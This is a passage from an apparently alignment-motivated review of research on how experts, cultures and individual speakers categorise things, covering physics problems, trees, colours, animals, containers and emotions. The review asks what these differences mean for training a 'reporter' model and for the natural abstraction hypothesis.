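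The comparison rests on one person at each level, and the professor had already spent a lot of time working out how to solve the problems for another task. The beginner and the professor also probably don't have different concepts in the sense that matters here. The instructions told everyone to sort by method of solution. If the beginner thinks that the same method solves both rope problems, he has a false belief about physics that a good teacher could correct. When Chi and colleagues asked two other novices for their "basic approach" to each problem, the novices either made very general remarks or started writing equations, which suggests that they did not know the methods and so could hardly have sorted by them.

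The experts still had the beginners' concepts. When one expert was asked to say everything she could about inclined-plane problems, she described the surfaces, blocks and friction much as a novice did, but she also explained which laws apply and when. She could easily have told a novice whether a problem involved a slope.

Later studies found a less sharp division between experts and novices. *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* (Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre, 1989) asked people to judge whether two mechanics problems would be solved by similar methods. Novices relied mostly on surface features, but under some conditions they used the underlying principles. Novices who used principles more also solved problems better. Experts relied mostly on principles, but they did worse when the surface features suggested the wrong answer.

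Mason and Singh (2011), in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, tested much larger groups: 180 students in a calculus-based physics course, 109 and 114 students in two algebra-based classes, 21 graduate students and seven faculty members. They could include only seven of the original problems, because the others no longer existed. None of the novices in 1981 had made a category for Newton's second law or for energy principles. In the algebra-based class of 109, the weaker kind of class, 18% used Newton's second law for at least some of those seven problems and 31% used energy principles. Only 19% made a category for ramps, compared with half of the original novices, who sorted the full set of cards.

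Mason and Singh suggest that the novices in 1981 may have forgotten their mechanics. This seems unlikely, since Chi and colleagues say the novices had just finished the course. But the tasks did differ, since the newer one was a written exercise in class and let students put a problem in more than one group. The exact wording of the original instructions is lost, so nobody can repeat the experiment precisely.

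The larger study also makes it harder to say who the experts are. By standards that physics teachers helped set, students in the calculus course put 34.4% of the problems into good categories, compared with 18.7% for students in the algebra course who sorted the same problems. Many calculus students did as well as graduate students, and the faculty did far better than both. Even the faculty did not have a single standard. Force and energy methods both solve some of the 1981 problems, and the assistant who classified those problems chose the method he found simplest or most elegant. Physics faculty disagreed when Mason and Singh asked them whether elegance should decide such cases, and many thought that any grouping by a correct method counted as expert.

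*Expert and Novice Categorization of Introductory Physics Problems* (Wolf, 2012) reports that most experiments cannot reproduce the clean result of the original. Wolf compared 18 experts with 23 novices and found that expertise explained less of the variation than whether someone was a "stacker" or a "spreader". Roughly, stackers make a few large piles and spreaders make many small ones, whatever they know about physics. So a person who makes more piles may not have finer concepts. Wolf also found that to separate experts from novices reliably, researchers had to choose easy problems from many different chapters that called for different kinds of reasoning.

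When researchers choose cards to bring out a difference, developers could learn from the sort that the difference exists. But the share of cards on which people disagree is a poor guide to how often they would disagree at work, which is what a reporter's error rate depends on.

### Tree experts in different jobs

Experiments with tree experts avoid the main problem with the physics studies, because all the experts know a great deal about trees. In *Categorization and reasoning among tree experts*, Medin, Lynch and colleagues (1997) gave 24 people who worked with trees around Chicago the names of 48 species and asked them to group the trees that "go together by nature". Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), who later asked the same people to rate the trees, describe the sort in detail in *Tall is typical*. Five of the experts were taxonomists, who worked mainly in research and education. Nine were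 landscapers, who chose trees to suit particular settings, and ten were parks maintenance workers, who planted, pruned, treated and removed trees.

The 24 experts sorted in similar ways. Most of their groups reflected biological kinds or physical form, and the experts passed a statistical test called the Cultural Consensus Model, which checks whether people agree closely enough to be drawing on one shared view. The distances between items in the taxonomists' sorts correlated .97 (1 would be a perfect match) with those in the scientific classification.

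The taxonomists made no groups based on what people want from trees. Landscapers made the most, including street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. Maintenance workers' main group of this kind was weed trees, which grow fast, have weak wood and cause a lot of work, for example by dropping branches, blocking gutters or coming up where nobody planted them. Apart from these groups, maintenance workers differed from taxonomists in how much weight they gave various physical features.

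The weed groups cut across botanical ones. In the sorts that Lynch and colleagues tabulate, the experts put the Siberian elm in a weed group 11 times and the American elm only once. They put the box elder, which botanists class as a maple, in a weed group 13 times and the sugar maple never. A taxonomist and a maintenance worker could agree on every fact about these four trees and still sort them differently, because their concepts differ or at least because each uses a different concept when asked what goes together.

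The instructions allow the second interpretation, since "by nature" may suggest botany to a taxonomist and something looser to a landscaper. Landscapers also had the botanical concepts. When Medin and colleagues asked them how a new property would spread from one kind of tree to another, the landscapers reasoned from scientific groups, not from the groups based on usefulness that they had made when sorting.

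In the later study, Lynch and colleagues asked the 24 experts and 20 undergraduates how good an example of "tree" each of the 48 species was. The two groups' ratings correlated only .38. The only reliable predictor of the undergraduates' ratings was whether they had heard of the tree. The experts' ratings depended mainly on height and weediness, with tall trees that caused little trouble rated highest. With other factors held constant, the experts' ratings correlated .54 with height and −.59 with weediness, but only about .35 with a tree's average similarity to the other trees.

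The occupations differed somewhat here too. Taxonomists and landscapers both preferred tall trees, but height did not reliably predict maintenance workers' ratings. Even so, the ratings of any two occupations correlated between .75 and .81, so experts in different occupations differed much less from each other than from the undergraduates.

Some of the gap between experts and undergraduates again comes from ignorance. Few of the undergraduates had heard of the Amur maple, but as a group they rated it the best example of a tree, probably because they assumed it was like the maples they knew. The experts, who knew it was a small tree, ranked it 46th. The ratings also measure how good an example something is, rather than whether it counts as a tree at all. A person who considers the Amur maple a poor example will normally still answer yes to "Is that a tree?", and that is the answer a reporter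 would have to give.

### Reasoning about tree diseases

*Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought* (Coley, Medin and colleagues, 1996) reports early results from asking people in the three occupations questions like this one: if one disease affects white pines and weeping willows, and another affects two kinds of birch, which is likely to affect more other kinds of trees? One reason to choose the first is that a disease that attacks two very different trees could probably attack many others. Taxonomists chose the more varied pair 86% of the time and landscapers 71%, but maintenance workers only 27%. Almost all the maintenance workers chose the birch disease in this example, often because birches are widely planted and fall ill easily, which would give the disease more chances to spread. Experts with and without college degrees did not differ reliably, so general education does not seem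 to explain the result.

The fuller study, *Expertise and category-based induction* (Proffitt, Coley and Medin, 2000), found less sign of reasoning from variety. Its three experiments asked people from the same three occupations which disease would affect more other kinds of trees, then which would affect all trees, and finally asked the experts to list the trees each disease would affect. The variety within the pair of trees each disease was first said to affect made little or no difference. Experts often expected a disease to spread to other trees in the same family, or reasoned about causes and habitats. *Knowledge and Category-Based Induction*, by Coley, Shafto and colleagues, reports that 56% of the experts' explanations mentioned causal or ecological factors, such as where a tree grows and how well it resists disease.

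The researchers had measured variety by the experts' own sorts. The piles were therefore a poor guide to what the experts would conclude about a disease, though they were a fair record of which trees the experts considered similar.

Coley, Shafto and colleagues describe two further studies in which experts changed their groupings to suit the question. In one, commercial fishermen and undergraduates learned that two sea creatures shared either an unnamed property or a disease, and chose which other creatures would have it too. The undergraduates relied on biological similarity in both cases. The fishermen did the same for the property, but expected the disease to pass to animals that eat infected ones.

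The other study asked musicians and non-musicians to sort 25 composers by style, and then asked how strongly a technique's use by some composers suggested that others used it. Non-musicians' ratings followed the sorts. Musicians' ratings followed the sorts when they had to answer quickly, but not when they had time to think. One musician said that Mozart and Bon Jovi, who were far apart in the sorts, both use a strong beat. A reporter trained on such sorts might learn the grouping that experts use when rushed and miss the one they would want for a careful answer.

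### Disagreement within a profession

Experts in the same profession can also lack a shared concept of their own subject. In *Behavioural biologists do not agree on what constitutes behaviour*, Levitis, Lidicker and Freund (2009) surveyed 174 members of three scientific societies that study behaviour. They asked whether respondents accepted general statements about behaviour and whether particular cases counted as behaviour, such as a spider spinning a web, a person sweating in hot air and a plant bending towards the light. Respondents disagreed widely with one another and with published definitions.

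Respondents didn't need to learn anything new about sweat to answer the question, so these look like real differences in concepts. They occur among people who would all call themselves experts on behaviour. Some respondents contradicted themselves by accepting a general statement that did not fit their answers about cases. A developer who wanted a reporter to use "the biologist's concept of behaviour" would have to decide which biologist to follow, and whether to use that biologist's definition or her judgements about cases.

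In *Expert or Esoteric?*, Starmans and Friedman (2020) compared how 204 philosophers, 1,581 academics from seven other disciplines and 336 laypeople judge whether someone knows something or merely believes it. Several of their cases were Gettier cases, named after Edmund Gettier, in which a person has good reasons for a belief that turns out to be true partly by luck. Suppose a man leaves his watch on a table and, while he is in the shower, a thief steals it and leaves another watch in its place. The man still believes, correctly, that there is a watch on the table, but does he know it?

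In some cases of this type, laypeople and the other academics said that the person had knowledge, while philosophers said that he did not. When Starmans and Friedman reminded participants that the person could be mistaken, laypeople and the other academics became much less willing to say that he knew, but the philosophers were unaffected. All participants read the whole story, so they have the same facts. If people who study knowledge professionally count as the experts, most academics agree with laypeople rather than with the experts. And if a reminder can change a layperson's answer, the target for a reporter depends on both who asks the question and how they ask it.

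### Which differences allow an exact translation

Three patterns in these studies matter for a reporter. Experts may draw extra distinctions inside lay categories, cut across lay categories, or group things by the purpose of their work. To see which patterns allow an exact translation from expert to lay terms, let *e*(*x*) be the group in which an expert puts a case *x*, and *l*(*x*) the group in which a layperson puts it. An exact translation is a function *t* such that *l*(*x*) = *t*(*e*(*x*)) for every case. It exists if and only if no expert group contains cases that the layperson separates.

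Extra distinctions meet this condition. Coley and colleagues cite Tanaka and Taylor (1991), a study of people who were expert in one domain and novices in another, as evidence that experts' most natural categories can be narrower than other people's. An expert might say "robin" where someone else says "bird", and anyone who knows that every robin is a bird can translate the first answer into the second. Two of the physicists whom Chi and colleagues interviewed differed in the same way. One used "work" for problems in which friction or a similar force takes energy out of the system, and "conservation of energy" for the rest. The other called both kinds "conservation of energy". The second physicist's labels can be worked out from the first's, but not the reverse. A reporter that gave only the coarser answer would leave out a distinction that the first physicist uses.

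When expert categories cut across lay ones, no exact translation exists. The professor put five of the 20 mechanics problems under conservation of energy. The beginner put two of these with other hanging blocks, one with springs, one with inclined planes and one by itself. Someone who hears only "conservation of energy" cannot tell which of those four piles the beginner put a given problem in. To answer in the beginner's terms, a reporter would have to go back to the problem, which may be easy if the predictor represents the spring and the slope as well as the law.

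When people group trees by purpose, knowing the species is sometimes enough to predict the group. Knowing only that a tree is an elm isn't enough to predict whether a maintenance worker would call it a weed, because the Siberian elm usually is one and the American elm usually isn't. The full species name would be enough for anyone who had that worker's list of weeds. Other groups also depend on the place. Landscapers in Chicago want street trees that tolerate road salt and stay clear of electrical wires, so the same species might fall into a different group in a city that never salts its roads. A reporter that knew the species of every tree would still need to know where the landscaper planned to plant each one.

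## Comparisons across languages and cultures

The landscapers and maintenance workers in Chicago share a city, a language and the same trees, so their differences come mainly from their jobs. People who grow up on different continents speaking different languages have much less in common. If they nevertheless divided a domain the same way, a reporter could use that division for almost anyone. Researchers have looked for such agreement in colours, plants and animals, household objects, emotions and, more recently, whole vocabularies.

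### Colour words

If two people look at the same painted chip in the same light and disagree about whether it is green, their concepts of green differ.

In *Basic Color Terms* (1969), Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared 20 languages and argued that they all draw their main colour words from the same eleven categories, which English calls white, black, red, yellow, green, blue, brown, grey, orange, purple and pink. They thought languages acquire these words in a largely fixed order, beginning with dark and light, then red. The opposing view, which goes back to Franz Boas and Benjamin Lee Whorf, is that colour categories vary with language and culture.

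Many of the 20 languages came from industrial societies, which might have picked up the same categories from one another. Berlin, Kay and William Merrifield therefore ran the World Color Survey from 1976 to 1980. *Methodology for using a Bayesian nonparametric model to uncover universal patterns* reports that interviewers asked speakers of 110 unwritten languages, about 24 per language, to each name 330 colour chips, one at a time. Kay and Terry Regier later tested the data statistically, after what *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals* calls two decades of intense debate. They found that the centres of the categories lie closer together across languages than they would by chance.

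Some signs of the common categories appear even where people have few colour words. The Hadza, traditionally hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, could name an average of only 11.7 of 23 coloured tiles. But when a Hadza speaker used one word for a group of tiles, the group fell entirely within one of the proposed universal categories 74% of the time, according to *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed*. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who names few tiles makes small groups, which fit inside a large category fairly easily.

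The best-known evidence on the other side comes from the Berinmo of Papua New Guinea, who have five basic colour terms. *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* explains that one term covers most of what English speakers call green and blue, while another covers parts of green, yellow and orange. Earlier work with the Dani, also in New Guinea, had suggested that such differences were only verbal, because the Dani had two colour terms but seemed to remember colours much as English speakers do. Davidoff, Davies and Roberson (1999), in *Colour categories in a stone-age tribe*, got a different result with the Berinmo and concluded that it did not support universal colour categories. Roberson, Davies and Davidoff (2000), in *Color categories are not universal*, followed with a longer series of experiments on naming and memory.

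In a typical memory test, a person sees a colour briefly, then sees it again next to a similar one and has to say which one they saw before. English speakers do better if one of the two is green and the other blue. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* reports that Berinmo speakers do better across the boundaries between their own colour terms but not across the English ones. So the two groups' words go with a difference in how they remember colours, though probably not in what their eyes can tell apart. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* notes that studies of the smallest visible differences found no effect of category boundaries, although many studies of larger differences found one.

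Berinmo and English colour categories only partly overlap, so neither language's terms translate exactly into the other's. If the predictor represents the colour itself, a reporter can answer in either language, but someone has to specify which one.

### Why different colour vocabularies can work equally well

Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, explain both the similarities and the variety by treating colour words as compression. A speaker names a colour they have in mind, and a listener works out the colour from the word. The listener could do this very well if every colour chip had its own word, but the vocabulary would be enormous. A single word for all colours would make the vocabulary as simple as possible, but it wouldn't help the listener identify the colour.

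Let *M* be what the speaker has in mind, *W* the word, and *Y* the colour in the world. *M* is a small fuzzy region around a chip, because people cannot perfectly distinguish very similar colours. The theory measures two things in bits:

- complexity, *I*(*M*; *W*), is how much information the word carries about what the speaker has in mind;
- accuracy, *I*(*W*; *Y*), is how much information the word carries about the colour.

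An efficient vocabulary minimises *I*(*M*; *W*) − β*I*(*W*; *Y*), where the first term is complexity, *I*(*W*; *Y*) is accuracy, and β is the weight given to a bit of accuracy relative to a bit of complexity. If β is 1 or less, the gain in accuracy never outweighs the added complexity, so a single word is enough. As β rises above 1, new categories appear, until in the limit each chip has its own word.

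Zaslavsky and colleagues worked out this limit for the 330 chips and found that the 110 surveyed languages and American English all came close to it. For each language, they also found the best-fitting value of β and compared the language's categories with the ideal vocabulary for that value. The average distance was 0.18, where 0 means identical, compared with 0.47 for an earlier theory that measured complexity by counting words. Changing β alone therefore reproduces much of the variety among real languages.

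The calculation needs an estimate of how often people want to talk about each colour. Zaslavsky and colleagues derived it from the naming data, which might make the languages look more efficient than they are, but the fit was just as good for languages they had left out of the estimate. They also assumed that everyone has the same needs, which they describe as a simplification. *Color naming reflects both perceptual structure and communicative need* (2018) argues that people's needs and eyesight both shape their colour words.

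If languages differed only in β, a reporter's task would be fairly easy, because one vocabulary would be roughly a finer version of another. But efficiency does not determine where the boundaries go. Imagine eight equally common hues, evenly spaced around a circle, and a language with two colour words that each cover four neighbouring hues. There are four ways to divide the circle like this. By symmetry, they all have the same accuracy and the same complexity (one bit), so they are equally efficient. Suppose one person has a word for hues 1 to 4 and another has a word for hues 3 to 6. They will disagree about hues 1, 2, 5 and 6, which is half of all cases, so their vocabularies conflict exactly as badly as Alice's and Bob's concepts of "secure".

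Real colours are less symmetrical, so some boundaries are better than others, but much choice remains. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023), in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*, generated 800 artificial vocabularies with between three and ten words. They chose the central colour of each category at random and kept only vocabularies about as complex as human ones. All of these were highly efficient and tended to be more efficient than the human languages, but 38% were unlike every language in the survey by the paper's threshold for similarity.

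Something besides efficiency must therefore keep human languages similar. Carlsson and colleagues suggest that it is the combination of learning words from others and using them to communicate. They trained pairs of neural networks, a speaker and a listener, over many generations. Each new speaker learned colour names from the previous speaker's examples, played a game in which the listener had to guess a colour from its name, and then produced 300 examples for the next speaker. The vocabularies began at random and became both efficient and more like human ones. Neither learning alone nor communication alone produced both results as clearly. *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems* (Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment that used only a communication game. Those networks also developed vocabularies about as efficient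 as human ones, but Carlsson and colleagues point out that the categories did not always resemble human categories.

These results pose a problem for the natural abstraction hypothesis. As it predicts, networks without human eyes or brains arrive at compact summaries of colour. But many different summaries are about equally good, and moving the boundary between green and blue by one chip makes a summary only very slightly worse. This is hard to reconcile with Wentworth's claim that natural abstractions are never arbitrarily close together.

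### Plants and animals

Living things should be a better case for the hypothesis, since there are gaps between species. No animal is halfway between a horse and a cow in the way that turquoise is halfway between green and blue.

López, Atran and colleagues (1997), in *The Tree of Life*, asked Itza' Maya elders in the Guatemalan rainforest and students in Michigan to sort the mammals of their own regions. The elders farmed and hunted in the forest, while the students knew little about wild animals. Still, the two groups' classifications agreed substantially with each other and with the scientific one. They also differed from the scientific one in some of the same ways. Both groups put the cat and dog families together, although zoologists consider each closer to other carnivores, and both put the opossum with skunks and porcupines, although it is a marsupial.

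The students sorted mostly by appearance, especially size. The Itza' also considered where animals live. Coley and colleagues report that many Itza' grouped monkeys with other climbing animals, such as the kinkajou, and set the otter apart because it was the only one that lived in water.

This agreement depended on how the researchers asked. In *The Native Mind*, Medin and Atran describe early trials in which they told the Itza' to put similar animals together. People sorted by many different uses and agreed very little. Horses could go with cows because tapirs don't carry loads, or tapirs could go with cows because nobody eats horses at festivals. But the researchers knew that the Itza' had classed the horse as a kind of tapir when the Spanish brought it in the sixteenth century, which is zoologically sensible. The two animals still share a name, and in interviews the Itza' called them companions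 by nature. When the researchers instead asked which animals "go together by nature", they got the orderly classifications they reported. American students sorted the same way under either instruction.

The Itza' chose the groups themselves, so their agreement with the students is real. But they evidently had several classifications, and only one matched the students'. Atran, Medin and Ross (2004) say that people within a single culture often classify living things differently for different purposes, for example as harmful or beneficial. A reporter would have to recognise from the question which classification a person had in mind.

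People from different cultures seem to agree most about kinds at the level of oaks and trout. In another study, researchers told Itza' people and American students that all members of one group could catch a disease, then asked whether all members of a wider group could catch it too. Both the Itza' and the students readily extended the disease from white oaks to all oaks, but much less readily from oaks to all trees. Coley and colleagues had not expected this of the students, because earlier experiments found that American students know and recognise more at the level of "tree" and "fish". The students apparently assumed that oaks have something important in common without knowing what it was. If so, a student who asks whether a tree is an oak may well want a botanist's answer rather than her own best guess. That would make it easier to justify a common target for the reporter.

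People agree less about the boundaries of broader categories. The Itza' word for birds, *ch'iich'*, includes bats. If a bat gets into a storehouse and an Itza' farmer asks in his own language whether a bird got in, the correct answer is yes. People can also differ over whether "animal" includes humans. Medin and Atran describe children in rural Wisconsin who would not extend an unfamiliar property from an animal to humans, often because "people are not animals". Children of the Menominee, a Native American people whose reservation lies next to the same county, did not show this reluctance. In the Menominee origin story, people descend from a bear, and Menominee clans are named after animals.

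### Similar sorts, different conclusions

López and colleagues also asked people to reason about the animals they had sorted. In one question, wolves and deer had one disease, wolves and coyotes had another, and the students had to say which disease all the other mammals on an island had. The students chose the disease of the more varied pair 96% of the time. The Itza' did so 35% of the time when answering similar questions about their own animals.

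Coley and colleagues rule out the explanation that the Itza' did not understand the value of a varied sample. When asked how to check several bags of corn before buying them, the Itza' preferred to see cobs from two different bags rather than two from the same bag. But they knew how diseases spread among animals. One woman thought that tapirs and squirrels would probably share a disease only if a bat had bitten both, whereas rats and mice stay close together and could pass it on by themselves. She therefore expected the disease of the rats and mice to spread further.

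Bailenson and colleagues (2002) added a third group in a study of birds to separate the effects of culture from those of knowledge. They compared American bird watchers, American novices recruited on a campus, and Itza' Maya. Everyone sorted 104 pictures of birds from the Chicago area and 104 of birds from Guatemala. Medin and Atran give the average correlations between each group's sorts and scientific classification.

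| Group | Chicago birds | Guatemalan birds |
|---|---|---|
| American novices | .38 | .34 |
| American bird watchers | .60 | .70 |
| Itza' Maya | .45 | .61 |

The Itza' had no training in Western biology and did not know the Chicago birds, but they sorted them in a way that was closer to scientific taxonomy than American novices who lived around the birds did. The bird watchers' sorts were also more like those of the Itza' than those of the novices. Expertise, at least in this domain, seems to make people from different cultures classify things more similarly.

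The three groups still reasoned differently. The researchers named two pairs of birds, each pair with its own disease, and asked which disease was more likely to occur in all birds. When the choice involved a songbird, the bird watchers preferred it 66% of the time and the novices 86%, but the Itza' only 40%. The Itza' consider large game birds such as the ocellated turkey the truest birds, and they know more about them. The large difference over varied pairs in the mammal study did not recur. The bird watchers and the novices chose the more varied pair 58% of the time and the Itza' 45%, and none of these figures differed reliably from chance. The 96% in the mammal study may therefore reflect the questions as much as how Americans think.

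These studies may also exaggerate the differences between whole populations. López and colleagues deliberately chose elders who still spoke Itza', although most Itza' now speak mainly Spanish. Medin and Atran defend this as a way to find cultural differences that a random sample might hide. A developer who wanted to know what a typical Itza' user means by a word would need a random sample.

### Testing whether a group has one shared model

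Before researchers average a group's sorts, they usually apply cultural consensus analysis, the test that the Chicago tree experts passed. It starts with a table of how well each pair of people agrees, and tests whether a single shared model could have produced the table.

Suppose a culture has one set of answers to some yes-or-no questions. Ann knows a fraction *a* of them, Ben knows a fraction *b*, and both guess when they don't know. They will both know the answer to a fraction *ab* of the questions and match by luck on half of the rest, so their answers match with probability *ab* + (1 − *ab*)/2. After a correction for luck, their agreement is *ab*. So if there is one shared model, the agreement between any two people should be the product of two numbers, one for each person.

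A statistical method called factor analysis finds the numbers that best reproduce the table. Ross and Medin, in *Ethnography and Experiments*, list three signs of a consensus. The first factor, which represents the shared model, must be much larger than the second (a common rule of thumb is at least three times as large). It must also account for a large part of the variation, and everyone's score on it must be positive and fairly high.

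A group can pass this test even if its members have different concepts. Suppose half the members have one concept and half have another, everyone applies their own concept consistently, and the two camps give opposite answers in a fraction *d* of cases. The ratio of the first factor to the second is then (1 − *d*)/*d*. A population split equally between Alices and Bobs, for whom *d* is one half, has a ratio of 1 and clearly fails. But if the camps disagree in a quarter of cases, the ratio is 3, the first factor accounts for 75% of the variation, and everyone has the same high positive score. The group then passes, although any single target would be wrong for half its members in a quarter of cases.

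Ross and Medin therefore also look at residual agreement, which is the agreement between two people minus what the shared model predicts. In the example with a quarter of cases in conflict, the model predicts agreement of .75 for every pair. Actual agreement is 1 within a camp and .5 between camps, so the residuals reveal the two camps.

Measured agreement also depends on how researchers count it. Ross and Medin asked 130 Tzotzil Maya in southern Mexico to list all the trees they could think of, and found a strong consensus. But the researchers had also counted two people as agreeing about a tree when neither mentioned it. When they counted only the trees that both people named, agreement fell sharply.

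### Fish experts in Wisconsin

Researchers used the same tools to find a subtle difference between two groups of skilled fishermen. Ross and Medin describe a study of 15 Menominee experts and 15 from the mostly white community next to the reservation, whom the researchers call majority-culture experts. The groups were equally experienced, with a median of 40 years of fishing, and caught largely the same fish in the same ways. They sorted 44 local species into groups of fish that "go together".

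The 30 experts, taken as one group, easily passed the consensus test. The first factor was 7.6 times as large as the second and accounted for 57% of the variation. But the Menominee agreed with one another more than the shared model predicted. Both groups' sorts reflected how big a fish grows and how desirable it is, and the Menominee sorts also reflected habitat.

The researchers then asked whether each of 21 species affected each of the others, which made 210 pairs. They looked at the relations that at least 70% of either group reported. Both groups reported 85% of these, only the Menominee reported 14%, and only the majority-culture experts reported 1%. The Menominee thought of the whole life cycle, including which fish eat the young of other species, while the majority-culture experts thought mainly of adult fish.

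Two further results suggest that the majority-culture experts did not know less about ecology. When the researchers asked everyone to put together the fish that are found together, the two groups no longer differed reliably. The researchers also repeated the questions about relations at a slower pace, with only 34 pairs. The majority-culture experts reported an average of 29.3 relations, compared with 17.0 for the same pairs in the faster task, and the difference from the Menominee disappeared. Most of the majority-culture experts had done the first task a year or two earlier and could have thought about it since, but the Menominee had the same opportunity and their answers did not change.

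So each group had the other's concepts, but different ones came to mind first, as may also have happened with the Chicago landscapers and taxonomists. Developers who collect labels quickly may give a reporter two target concepts where a slower method would have given it one.

### Containers

People make jars and bottles for particular purposes, and factories can produce almost any shape in between. In *Knowing versus Naming*, Malt, Sloman and colleagues (1999) showed photographs of 60 ordinary containers to speakers of American English, Argentinian Spanish and Mandarin Chinese. They asked people to name the objects and to sort them by physical similarity, function and overall similarity.

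| Language | Number of categories | Largest category |
|---|---|---|
| English | 7 | *jar*, 19 objects |
| Spanish | 15 | *frasco*, 28 objects |
| Mandarin | 5 | *píng*, 40 objects |

Spanish had more than twice as many categories as English, but its largest category was bigger than any English one and included objects that English speakers divided between jars and bottles. The languages' categories were therefore not simply finer and coarser versions of one another. The three groups of speakers agreed much more closely when sorting the objects by similarity than when naming them.

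So two people can agree on which objects are alike and still give opposite answers to "Is that a jar?" Part of the reason is probably historical, since a new container often inherits the name of an older one it replaced. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) extends the compression theory from colours to household containers and animals, and finds that their names are efficient too. But as with colours, several different vocabularies can be efficient. A reporter trained to match people's similarity judgements would learn something all three groups share, but it still could not predict what any of them would call a particular object.

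### Emotions and whole vocabularies

Researchers can't show people an emotion as they can a colour chip, so they have compared emotion words indirectly. *Emotion Semantics Show Both Cultural Variation and Universal Structure* (Jackson, Watts and colleagues, 2019) uses words that name two concepts. Persian, for instance, has a word that can mean grief or regret. If many languages in a family use the same word for two emotions, speakers in that family probably consider the emotions closely related.

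Jackson and colleagues applied this method to 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages from 20 families. The families differed considerably in which emotions they linked, and geographically closer families had more similar patterns. But all of them distinguished emotions mainly by how pleasant they are and how much they excite the body.

A shared word is only rough evidence of a shared concept. English speakers call both jokes and strange smells "funny" without confusing the two. The differences in how people understand emotions may therefore be smaller than the differences in their words suggest. Still, the two dimensions common to all language families are too coarse for most questions. A reporter using only those dimensions could say that a patient is in an unpleasant and agitated state, but not whether he is anxious or angry.

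Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural Influences on Word Meanings Revealed through Large-Scale Semantic Alignment*, compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They used a computer to estimate from large bodies of text how closely the words within each language are related. They then checked whether a word and its translation have similar relations to their neighbours. For example, if "horse" is close to "cart" and far from "sport" in one language, its translation should be close to the translation of "cart" and far from the translation of "sport" in the other.

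Words for numbers, quantities and family relationships matched best across languages, while words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts matched much less well. Languages matched better if they were historically related, or if their speakers lived near one another or had similar cultures.

The poor result for natural kinds need not contradict the studies of folk biology, because the two kinds of study measure different things. Speakers of two languages might apply their words for "pig" to exactly the same animals, yet write about pigs quite differently because only one group eats them. Conversely, many languages have separate words for a mother's brother and a father's brother, both of whom English speakers call "uncle", although the words appear in much the same contexts. Comparing texts is therefore a poor way to tell whether words apply to the same things.

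*A Computational Analysis of Lexical Elaboration across Languages* (Khishigsuren, Regier and colleagues, 2025) used 1,574 bilingual dictionaries to test claims from earlier literature that some languages have unusually many words for a subject, as Mongolian is supposed to have for horses. The dictionaries supported 147 of the 163 claims. Extra words for kinds of horse need not prevent exact translation into English, because they may simply subdivide the category "horse", as "robin" picks out one kind of bird. But we can't tell from a word count whether the words subdivide one English category or cut across several.

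### Where a common human target is plausible

Familiar kinds of plants and animals are the best candidates for a common target. People with very different lives recognise many of the same kinds, and those who know the plants and animals well tend to agree. When they disagree, as they do about bats, it is usually over a wider category, and a reporter can avoid the problem by naming the animal. Number words are probably just as safe. Family words are less safe, but their meanings depend on facts about parents, sex and age, so a reporter with access to the family tree can answer correctly in any language.

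Languages draw different boundaries between colours and between containers, but their speakers seem to judge the similarities in much the same way. A reporter would therefore need a separate target for each language but could use the same underlying description for all of them. This is harder for emotions, because languages share so little of the description. For questions about someone's feelings, a developer should not assume that a concept taken from English speakers will work for everyone.

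The evidence supports the natural abstraction hypothesis more strongly for similarities than for category boundaries. Its defenders can fairly point to species and to the convergence between Itza' and American experts. They can also reply that a continuous domain like colour shouldn't be expected to have sharp natural boundaries, but this limits the hypothesis to domains that form distinct clusters, and many of the things people ask about don't. Agreement among humans is also weak evidence about other minds, since everyone in these studies had a human brain and senses. The colour-naming networks are a more direct test, and they matched the efficiency of people's colour naming more reliably than they matched people's categories.

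Most of these comparisons treat a language or a culture as a single unit. The colour researchers, for example, averaged all the speakers of each language into one naming pattern. Hadza speakers together used a mean of 8.1 different names for each tile, and averaging would hide that variation.

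## Differences among speakers of the same language

People who share a language, and even a university, disagree about what ordinary words apply to. McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978), in *Natural categories*, asked 30 students 540 questions about whether something belongs to a category, such as whether an apple is a fruit, and repeated the questions in a second session. The students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber isn't, but they disagreed about bookends. They also often changed their own answers between sessions on borderline items like bookends.

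If a person answers yes one day and no another, though the facts haven't changed, her concept may have no fixed boundary for a reporter to match. Two students who disagree about whether bookends are furniture might have different concepts of furniture, or they might share one vague concept and settle the case arbitrarily each time. To tell which, researchers have to ask each person more than once and check whether answers vary more between people than they do when the same person is asked again.

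In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, Hampton reanalysed the students' answers and found that the chance of a yes closely follows how typical of the category people consider the item. There were systematic exceptions, partly because some items were unfamiliar. Still, typicality ratings would give a developer a rough idea of which cases people will dispute.

### Counting the variants of a concept

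Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, compared people's answers with their own repeated answers and with other people's on a much larger scale. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States, half to judge ten common animals and half to judge ten American politicians. Each person got one target, such as the finch, and about 90 people judged each target. Each person answered 36 questions like "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?", one for every pair of the other nine animals. Each question came up twice, and people gave the same answer both times in 88% of cases.

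A statistical model then sorted the people who had judged the same target into clusters, and Marti and colleagues counted each cluster as one variant of the concept. Nobody fixes the number of clusters in advance. The model balances two considerations:

- The prior, called a Chinese restaurant process, favours a few large clusters. Imagine people entering a restaurant one by one. Each joins an occupied table with a probability proportional to the number of people already there, or starts a new table, which counts as much as one seated person.
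- The likelihood favours clusters whose members answer alike. Marti and colleagues set it so that two members of a cluster would agree on a question 88% of the time, as often as people agreed with themselves.

For two people, the prior gives even odds that they share a concept. Each question they agree on multiplies the odds by 2 × 0.88, or 1.76, and each disagreement multiplies them by 2 × 0.12, or 0.24. After 36 questions, they more likely than not share a concept if they agreed on at least 26. With 90 people, a computer has to search through many possible groupings, but it weighs them in the same way.

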